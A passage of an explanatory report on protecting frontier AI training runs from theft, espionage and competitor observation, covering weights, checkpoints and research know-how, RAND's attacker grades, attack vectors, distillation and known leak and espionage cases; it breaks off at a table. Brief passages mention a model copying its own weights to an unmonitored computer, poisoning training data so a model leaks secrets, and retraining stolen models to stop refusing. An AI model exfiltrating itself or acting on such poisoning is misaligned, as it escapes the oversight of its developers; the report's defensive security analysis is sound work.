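# Security of frontier AI training runs against theft, espionage and competitor observation

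## What a training run produces and who might want it

A frontier model is an AI model at least as capable as any other that existed when its developer built it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produce these models in training runs, which are computations, often lasting months, that turn huge quantities of text and other data into a model that can write, program and solve problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The training run produces a file, and anyone who gains access to that file can make a copy that works as well as the original.

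A rival may care more about the methods used to build a model than about the model itself, while a government may only want to know how far a company has progressed, so the company would lose something different in each case.

### From data to a released model

Frontier developers publish little about their own training runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) provides an unusually full public record of six models that the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released for free, along with their data, code and logs. The largest is not a frontier model, but it went through the same broad stages, so it is a good worked example.

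A frontier AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each part of a network affects the next. Pretraining starts from weights that hold no knowledge. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. The K2 Team's largest model went through 450,000 rounds of adjustment, each on about 34 million tokens, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months for leading models and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

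Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) note in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that frontier developers now add a middle stage, about which little is public. In the K2 Team's version, the model keeps predicting text, but the text is longer and more carefully chosen, and some of it records AI agents at work.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a checking program or a person scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its largest model this way, including one for web search and one for scientific reasoning, and then merged their weights into one model, which took a few minutes. A final round of training on worked demonstrations filled the remaining gaps. Everything after the middle stage took 13.3 days.

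Chips fail often at this scale, so the software saves the state of the run at intervals, in what are called checkpoints. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 rounds, or some 1,800 over 450,000 rounds. It deleted all but roughly one in twenty as it went, and copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage as a backup. Each checkpoint contains a model that already works to some degree. Nearly halfway through pretraining, the team discarded everything in the saved state except the weights and continued training from those. An attacker therefore need not wait for a run to finish, and a developer who guarded only the final file would leave earlier checkpoints exposed.

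After training, a developer tests the model and often lets its own staff use it before anyone else can. During this time the developer has a capability that nobody outside can buy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such period, when staff had limited use of a model trained for long-running tasks. They saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests.

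Some developers release a model by publishing its weights for anyone to download, as the K2 Team did, which leaves nothing to steal. Others keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model's answers, usually through an app or a programming interface (API). Selling access also creates more copies of the weights. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, a model in service runs on rented chips and in shared data centres across many locations, and its weights stay the same through millions of requests.

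### The assets and where they sit

Of the assets involved, the weights have drawn the most attention. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing how to protect them. It lists five settings where a developer has to guard the weights: the training run, research on the trained model, the company's own use, the public API, and installations on a customer's premises.

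Developers commonly store each weight, or parameter, in two bytes, so the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes. That figure is illustrative, since frontier developers rarely publish parameter counts, but the calculation holds where outsiders can check it. The K2 Team's largest model, for example, has 379 billion parameters and a 758-gigabyte weight file. Storing each weight less precisely, in one byte, would halve the file at some risk to quality. RAND considers the size of frontier weights an advantage for the defender, because moving terabytes out of a network is easier to notice than moving a document.

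Code is much smaller and more scattered. It sits in shared repositories and on engineers' machines. The K2 Team's release spans 17 repositories. Training data are the largest asset, at 21.6 terabytes for the same release, and are kept in mass storage. RAND thought data less worth guarding than weights, partly because developers scrape much of it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers. That argument has weakened since 2024. About 10 trillion of the tokens used to train the K2 models are synthetic, meaning that other models wrote or rewrote them, and a closed developer's equivalent would exist nowhere else.

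Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND paper (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), they are found in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads, often in several of those places at once. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but others can be explained in a few sentences, so no limit on network traffic would stop those from leaking.

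Records of progress are the asset outsiders are least likely to think of. They include logs, test results and the curve of the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Developers keep them on internal dashboards or with an outside tracking service. The K2 Team's public logs, for example, show that the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 late in the first phase of pretraining. A little later, the team had to restart from the same checkpoint more than forty times before going back to an earlier one got the run past the problem. A competitor who obtained a closed developer's log would learn the developer's schedule, what had gone wrong and what had fixed it, but would not have the model itself.

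### Theft, imitation and observation

Theft here means obtaining, without authorisation, a copy of something the developer held privately. The developer keeps the original but is no longer the only one to have it. Imitation, technically called distillation, means training a different model on the outputs that the developer's model gives its users. Observation means working out from external signs what a developer has or is doing, such as how much computing capacity it owns or whether a large run is under way.

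The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what the other party holds afterwards, and how it got there.

Copying a checkpoint without the developer's consent is clearly theft, because the thief then has the developer's own model as it stood on the day of the copy. This is true even if the checkpoint came from the middle of a run and the finished model turned out much better.

Theft is harder to identify when what is taken is a remembered idea. If an engineer changes employer and uses a confidential training technique in the new job, this is still theft, even though nothing crossed a network and no file is missing, because the new employer now holds something the old one kept private. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take the same view, treating an insider who passes on an insight as acting without authorisation even if the insider was entitled to know it. They exclude general machine-learning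 knowledge that is already public. In practice, it can be hard to separate an engineer's skill from an employer's secrets. Two laboratories can also arrive at the same idea independently, which is not theft.

Buying a model's answers is ordinary use of a product, but collecting them in bulk to train another model is imitation. US security agencies accuse six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In the definition given in Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), the captured outputs are used to train a *different* model, which separates the practice from theft. The imitator gets new weights, and perhaps only some of the original's abilities.

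RAND lists distillation among the ways of attacking weights, alongside model extraction, which recovers a model's parameters or architecture from its responses. Grouping them makes sense for a defender, who has to watch the same API for both. But of the two, only extraction belongs with theft, because when it succeeds the attacker gets part of the developer's own model. Even perfect security for the weight file would not prevent distillation.

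Photographing a data centre by satellite is a form of observation. The photographer may learn that a company is building, and roughly how much, but gets neither a working model nor the method for making one. Outsiders have reason to want such evidence because developers disclose so little. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited 41 releases of open-weight and open-source models, whose developers one would expect to be forthcoming. Only two releases met their standard for reporting the computation used in the final training run.

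Stealing training logs resembles both theft and competitor observation, because the thief takes a private document and learns about the run's progress. It counts as theft because access controls could have prevented it, which is not true of observation by satellite.

### RAND's grades of attacker and protection

How hard any of these assets is to steal depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. The figures are rough upper limits for an operation of each grade.

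| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicate, industrial spy, disgruntled employee | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
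| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored group, foreign intelligence agency | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5: a defender could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

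The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold again to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. It covers only a single operation and excludes the hacking tools and access to communications networks that a state has spent decades building. The dollar figures therefore understate the gap between a rich criminal gang and an intelligence agency.

RAND puts insiders in OC3 with the syndicates, even though an insider may have only a legitimate login and a grievance, with no budget and little hacking skill. It groups them because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

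RAND uses the word "likely" for SL1 to SL4 but claims only plausibility for SL5. The levels describe what an attacker could do, not whether it would choose to. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but that they reserve OC5 operations for the handful of targets they care about most. Whether a developer is one of those targets depends on how much a state values its weights.

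### What a thief would gain, and still lack

Stealing a model's weights spares a thief most of the work of training, because the weights embody the data, computation and methods that went into the run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Using a trained model is cheap by comparison; RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

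The obvious suspect is a commercial rival, which according to *CloakLM* could reuse stolen weights, adapt them or sell access to them "at negligible marginal cost", wiping out the original developer's advantage. Banerjee, in the short and admittedly hasty essay *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that anyone could make money this way. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia has too few chips to undercut OpenAI on price, and that if the stolen model were unreleased, its developer could put it on sale and win on scale. This argument is convincing for a thief short of chips, but much less so for a large technology company with its own data centres. Such a company would still risk being caught, because, as Banerjee points out, a developer can train its model to respond to a secret passphrase and then try that phrase on a suspected competitor's model. Using a stolen model secretly in-house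 therefore seems more promising for a thief than selling it openly.

A stolen model would appeal to criminals, terrorists and some governments because they could use it without supervision. A developer can refuse requests made through its API, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone who has the weights can avoid these controls and retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests. Banerjee's examples of what this could lead to include mass surveillance and weapons development.

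A state in a technological race may have a stronger reason to steal a model. If a developer's unreleased model speeds up AI research, perhaps fivefold in Banerjee's hypothetical example, a lagging country could steal it and use it for its own research. The months of internal use before release may therefore be the most tempting time to steal. A thief could also sell the model to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, though Banerjee suspects the real value is lower because free open-weight models are only a few months behind. Those free models would lower the value less for a buyer who wants a few months' lead.

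Some thieves might not want exclusive benefit from the weights. An activist who believes AI should be open, for example, could publish them. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish them, given the diplomatic consequences of being caught. The essay also lists the model itself as a potential thief, since it could copy its own weights to a computer where nobody monitors it.

Nearly all of these plans need chips. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to sit in the fast memory of the processors doing the arithmetic. The Nvidia H200, the chip on which the K2 Team trained, has 141 gigabytes. A standard server with eight of them has about 1.1 terabytes, enough for the team's 758-gigabyte model. The illustrative 2-terabyte model would need at least 15 such chips just to hold its weights, before allowing any working memory for its users. (A stolen training method demands far more,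 since it is of direct use only to someone with the chips, data and engineers for a run of their own.)

Beyond that minimum, the computing power a thief needs depends on how much they want to use the model. At RAND's price, a billion tokens would cost at most $5,000, which a small criminal group could afford. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies as a research workforce, takes data centres that few organisations have. A shortage of chips therefore hinders thieves who want to compete with the developer more than those who want a few unsupervised copies for something dangerous.

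## Theft of model weights

Weight theft means obtaining a copy of a model's weights without the developer's authorisation. The thief can then run the model on their own hardware for as long as they like, and the developer cannot switch it off.

An employee who copies model weights off the company's servers is stealing them, because permission to work with the weights does not include permission to remove them. A researcher or business partner who receives weights from the developer and passes them on breaks an agreement but does not steal them. Using a running model without permission, for example through a colleague's login, is not weight theft either, because the intruder gets only the model's answers. It does less damage than a leak, which gives strangers the whole model, and the developer can stop it by closing the account. Downloading weights that the developer has published is also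 not theft.

### How exposure changes from training to release

During training, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips and change at every training step. Customers don't need access to these machines, so there are relatively few ways for an attacker to get in. But the engineers who run the training need extensive access to the cluster, and the training software has to read and write every weight.

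A stored checkpoint is easier to copy than weights still being trained, because it is complete and no longer changing. Developers can encrypt it so that the file is useless without the key. Backups and forgotten test copies are a bigger worry because they may be less well protected than the original. RAND lists such copies as a separate attack route and considers it critical, even at the modest security level SL2, to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems.

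Once a model works, more of the developer's staff want to use it. Researchers retrain it for experiments, which can produce more full-size copies, and other employees use it through internal tools. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Letting staff use a model without being able to read its file would resolve part of this disagreement, and RAND points out that most work does not require free access to the full weights.

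Serving a model to customers puts more copies of its weights on servers that have to stay online and accept input from strangers. The weights are usually unencrypted in memory while the chips process them. Customers receive only the model's answers, but a flaw in the software between them and the model could give an attacker access to the server.

A developer that uses a cloud partner also has to trust the partner's staff, buildings and suppliers. Many developers train on rented chips too, so this exposure can begin during training. Exposure is greatest when a customer runs the model on its own premises, because the customer then holds the weights in a building the developer does not control.

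A model's weights tend to become more exposed to theft as the model moves towards release. An unreleased model is more valuable to steal than a released one, but it is also easier for the developer to keep off the internet.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND's 2024 study remains the most detailed public attempt to list the ways someone could steal model weights and judge who could use each method. It draws on a literature search for attacks on real systems and on interviews with 32 experts: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security; six government security specialists; six security industry experts; four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers; and two insider-threat specialists.

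RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. It included vectors that it found evidence someone had used successfully. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented thought new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used without the evidence becoming public.

The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker. RAND showed them its draft scores, collected corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, so RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages. Scores rise in steps of 20 percentage points, from 1 for a chance of success of up to 20% to 5 for a chance above 80%. The table gives the lowest and highest scores in each category.

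| Category | Vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–4 | 4–5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–5 |
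| Reaching isolated networks, side channels and wiretaps | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 2–5 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1–4 | 3–4 | 5 |

RAND's scores give an amateur no better than a middling chance of success with any of the 38 attack vectors. A crime syndicate or insider (OC3) gets the top score on two vectors, a state's standard operation (OC4) on nine and a top-priority state operation (OC5) on 20. Scores differ most clearly between attacker grades in the human intelligence category, which covers recruiting, pressuring and planting people. Bribery scores 1 for a lone professional and 4 for OC3. Placing a candidate in a job at the target company scores 1 for every grade below OC4, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

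RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if many obstacles remained. A score of 5, which means a better than 80% chance of success, can therefore overstate the chance of stealing the weights. If a theft took four steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole operation would succeed about 41% of the time. For most vectors, RAND also assumed that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and a frontier developer ought to be better protected.

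However, each score describes a single attempt, and a state can try again. Three independent attempts, each with a 41% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 79% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a developer that catches the first will probably tighten its defences. RAND did not publish a figure for a complete theft, and one cannot be calculated from its scores.

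The experts disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and anything at OC4 or OC5 than about ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers. The ratings are therefore least certain for the attackers most relevant to the argument about states.

Some of the scores are also out of date. The experts scored distillation only 2 for OC3 and OC4, but RAND marked it as a threat that could change very quickly. US agencies have since alleged industrial-scale distillation campaigns, which suggest that it did. Attackers also have better tools now. In congressional testimony for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Meserole (2026, *The AI Security Landscape*) reported that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage of a cyberattack, including the removal of data. Defenders have these tools too, so it is unclear whether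 the scores for a well-protected developer should go up or down.

### What has leaked so far

The best-known loss of weights is that of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights only to approved researchers, but about a week later somebody posted them online, and copies spread too widely for Meta to recall them. The leak probably came from someone Meta had approved to receive the weights. Meta soon changed course and published the weights of later Llama models itself, as VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* recounts.

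RAND counts LLaMA as an irreversible leak of a leading model and says there has arguably been one other, from the French developer Mistral in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither incident is strong evidence about whether an outsider could break into a developer that shares its weights with no one.

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights.

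US officials' serious accusations against Chinese companies concern imitation of American models, not theft of their weights. In a joint advisory on distillation published in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the companies copied billions of tokens of output. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Meserole's testimony treats distillation as a major threat and does not mention stolen weights.

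An incident in spring 2026 sounded closer to weight theft, at least in the headlines. Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, and offered it to about 40 companies so that they could fix their software first. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the programme, and used it regularly afterwards. Bloomberg had seen documents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems.

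There is good evidence that outsiders used Mythos, but this is not evidence that they stole its weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Despite the word "leaked" in the headline, the article describes people using the model, not holding its weights. David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group could get in, China already had. He may be right about access to the service, which he thought thousands of people at the partner companies could reach, but a state that got in the same way would have received only the model's answers, not its weights.

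### Could a capable state take the weights if it chose to?

Many people who work on AI security believe that a capable state could steal a frontier model's weights. They argue that the weights are valuable enough to justify a major operation, that they fit in one file, that a developer cannot lock the file away because the model has to run, and that states have beaten strong defences before. RAND came close to the same conclusion in 2024, when it judged that no one could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice.

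Model weights are clearly valuable, but a state that can mount only a handful of OC5 operations will use one to steal them only if it values them more than its other targets. For a model already on sale, distillation offers part of the benefit at much lower risk, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that it has significantly shortened development times and cut costs for the firms that use it. Outsiders can't distill an unreleased model because they can't collect its answers. But even an unreleased model's weights lose value within months as other models catch up, so a state that wanted to stay level would have to steal repeatedly and risk getting caught each time.

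Developers often split a large checkpoint of a model's weights into many pieces, but together the pieces contain everything the model learned. Algorithmic insights, by contrast, generally have no single digital form, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thinks a thief might be able to infer it from them. The size of the weights helps the defender, and limits on outgoing data can slow a transfer. Half the weights would not give a thief half the model's capabilities, so a developer that notices the copying partway through can still prevent the loss.

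Model weights are vulnerable while in use, though people sometimes overstate this weakness. Encryption protects a stored file, but ordinary chips can only calculate with the decrypted numbers, so a readable copy has to exist somewhere whenever the model is running. However, no person or internet-connected machine needs to be able to copy it out. A developer that sells access to millions of people has to connect the model to them somehow. If only its own staff use the model, the developer can isolate it far more, though this makes it less convenient to use.

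The argument rests heavily on past breaches. RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security include US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. In another case, attackers put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a computer security company. Not all of the attackers were states. Lapsus$, the group that took Microsoft's source code, was a criminal gang.

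But these examples are all successful attacks. Nobody publishes a list of the well-defended targets that states tried and failed to enter, so the examples show that strong defences can fail, but not how often. Some are also only loosely comparable to weight theft. The attack on Iran's nuclear programme, for example, was sabotage, which required getting destructive code into a protected network rather than getting terabytes out of one.

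RAND's experts disagreed on the conclusion. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every grade of attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The second view seems closer to the truth for a developer with ordinary commercial security, because the experts thought a state had many possible routes of attack and it could try repeatedly. That view is much less certain for a developer that has kept an unreleased model on isolated machines. Overall, the evidence suggests that a state could probably succeed if it gave the operation enough time and priority.

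All of this concerns a foreign state acting in secret. A government willing to use force or covert operations on its own soil has easier ways to steal weights from its own developers. RAND warns that companies in such countries would find it significantly harder to secure their weights than its ratings imply.

No case of a state stealing model weights has come to light, perhaps because no state has tried hard enough or because the defences have held. A state may also have succeeded without the theft becoming public. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public.

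The absence of public reports of theft is more reassuring if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a closed frontier model at 50%. If a theft had an 80% chance of becoming public by now, the absence of reports should lower that estimate to about 17%. If the chance were only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. The assumed probabilities are illustrative, but the second case seems closer to reality for an intelligence service that keeps what it steals to itself.

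For other thieves, a lack of reports is better evidence that no theft occurred. An activist who published the weights would reveal the theft at once, as happened with LLaMA. A company that sold access to a stolen model would have to let outsiders test it, including the developer it stole from.

The distillation campaigns are also weak evidence against the idea that anyone has stolen the weights of American models for Chinese companies. The companies would have had less reason to gather billions of tokens of answers from those models if they already had the weights. The campaigns are little evidence against theft by a spy agency that has not shared the weights. The public evidence is also incomplete, because the House Homeland Security Committee's report has a classified annex.

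## Loss of research know-how through people and documents

AI companies have lost research know-how to insiders and hackers, and some of the resulting disputes have reached court. A developer can't confine a technique to a few guarded servers when dozens of employees need to know it to do their jobs.

### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND sort algorithmic insights into three groups. Some, such as a new network design or a better way of cleaning data, improve pretraining. Others improve a model after pretraining. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model further using people's ratings of its answers. The rest make a finished model cheaper to run or better at answering. The researchers also describe six characteristics that affect how easily an insight can leak and how much a thief would want it.

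The most obvious difference between research insights and model weights is that insights are smaller, so a short call can be enough to pass one on. The most valuable insights are not always the large ones, which are harder to steal. The transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

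Access to know-how is also harder to restrict than access to weights. Most employees can use a model without being able to read its weights, but engineers have to know a training technique to apply it. Each person who learns it could pass it on, deliberately or by accident.

Each form in which an insight exists needs its own protection. Encrypting a design document, for example, doesn't stop the people who wrote it from revealing what they remember.

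Observability is how much outsiders can work out from the product. A model's response speed may reveal part of its architecture. Anyone who used an early reasoning model could see the basic idea, which is that the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Internal security can't protect an insight that users can infer from the product, but a subtle change to the training process may leave no visible sign.

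An insight's transferability and shelf life affect its value more than they affect its security. Stolen weights give the thief one model, while a good training technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Someone who stole RLHF before its inventors published it would not have gained a working model, but could have made each of their later models more useful. An insight's shelf life ends when a better technique replaces it or others discover it, which can take weeks or years.

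### How much time an insight is worth

One way to value an insight is to ask how long ordinary progress would take to produce the same saving in training compute. According to the figure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a technique that cuts compute fourfold is worth two halvings, or about 16 months of progress.

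More generally, if a technique cuts compute needs by a factor of *k*, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the technique is worth 12 × log *k* / log *g* months of efficiency progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the fourfold saving is worth only about nine months.

| Compute needed with the technique | Worth, if compute needs halve every 8 months | Worth, if efficiency improves sixfold a year |
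|---|---|---|
| 90% of the original | 1.2 months | 0.7 months |
| Half | 8 months | 4.6 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | 9.3 months |
| A tenth | 27 months | 15 months |

Ten techniques that each save 10% of compute together reduce it to about 35% of the original, if their effects combine fully. That saving equals a year of progress at the slower rate. An engineer who remembers ten such techniques could therefore be as useful to a rival as one who steals a single breakthrough.

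These figures measure the size of the advantage, not how long it lasts. Suppose a training run costs $200 million without the fourfold technique and $50 million with it. A rival that steals the technique saves $150 million on each such run until it would have found the technique anyway. If that would have taken six months, the rival saves money for only six months, even though the technique is worth nine or 16 months of progress.

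### How know-how gets out

RAND published its study in July 2026, but most of its expert evidence comes from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts took part in person and ten completed material separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts to check and expand on the findings. The experts judged whether each kind of attack was feasible for each grade of attacker, and the researchers converted these yes-or-no judgements into a five-point scale. The researchers also compared attackers' abilities with the strength of proposed defences to find security levels that were too weak or needlessly strict.

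The group included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence, but only one expert in AI research. It was therefore better placed to judge how insights might leak than how much a given defence would slow research.

The study lists 44 attack vectors, of which 38 carry over from RAND's work on weights. The six new ones are:

- former employees who share what they know
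- conversations designed to draw out secrets
- watching or listening from outside a building
- recording devices hidden inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later reveals or copies out sensitive information.

Most of these methods would be nearly useless for stealing weights, because nobody can read a trillion numbers off a screen, but a glimpse of a whiteboard may be enough to steal an idea.

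Participants worried most about human intelligence gathering. Experts RAND consulted earlier had given amateurs little chance of stealing weights this way, but participants rated it highly feasible for even the weakest attackers to obtain insights through people. Persuading an employee to copy a guarded file takes planning and perhaps a large bribe, but a researcher may explain a technique over dinner without realising that it is secret. AI researchers commonly discuss their work openly, and strangers have a good excuse to ask technical questions at conferences.

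These ratings are informed opinions about what could happen. They don't show how often it does.

### The known cases and what became of them

The fullest public record of such a loss concerns Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and founded his own AI company. Prosecutors said Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Justice Department announced his arrest in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began.

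In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. In August, a judge overturned part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting Ding of espionage because the evidence did not prove deliberate collusion with the Chinese government, but upholding the trade-secret conviction (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding was appealing that conviction in October, when the United States sanctioned his company and four related Chinese entities (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

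The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This helped Ding on the espionage charges, but it is not reassuring about security, because even a disorganised insider was able to take 2,000 pages from one of the world's largest technology companies.

Cases against the company that might benefit from stolen know-how are much harder to win. xAI, which makes the Grok models, accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but to no misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

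xAI tried again, this time focusing on a presentation that an engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to know what Li had learned while working on Grok 4. OpenAI replied that Li never worked there and that it had obtained no xAI secrets, as The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* recounts. Lin ruled that asking candidates about past work is routine and does not amount to asking for secrets. She dismissed the case in June 2026 without letting xAI amend it again, according to MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026). Neither ruling decided xAI's separate suit against a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI.

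Even if xAI had got further, it would have had to show that OpenAI used the stolen material. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, calls this one of the thorniest questions in such cases. A copied file can be matched with the original, but it is hard to tell from a model which techniques were used to train it, and its developer keeps those methods private. The law is therefore better at punishing a person who copies documents than at stopping a company from benefiting from what a new employee remembers.

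Outsiders have also obtained know-how. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI. Its executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. There has been no publicly known prosecution.

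In the most recent case, OpenAI staff found a recording device in September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company regularly used the room to discuss research and product plans, according to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026). On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. A judge initially ordered him held without bail as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026).

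Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November. On 24 November the judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, and the trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. Alfozan's lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation had finished. No court has decided whether Alfozan planted the device, and the public evidence does not show that anyone received a recording.

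Three of these four disputes concern employees, which fits the experts' worries but may also reflect which leaks are discovered. Employees leave login records and appear on security cameras, whereas a researcher who says too much to a stranger at a conference may never realize it. None of the cases establishes that a rival built a better model with stolen know-how, so they are better evidence of how insights get out than of the resulting damage.

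### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to match the same five attacker grades. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and builds on the corresponding protections for weights. A developer can choose different levels for insights and weights, for example if it thinks attackers are more likely to target its weights.

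Compartmentalisation separates the levels more than anything else. It means dividing information, staff and systems so that few people or machines hold the whole.

| Level | Designed to stop | How the developer divides its insights | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
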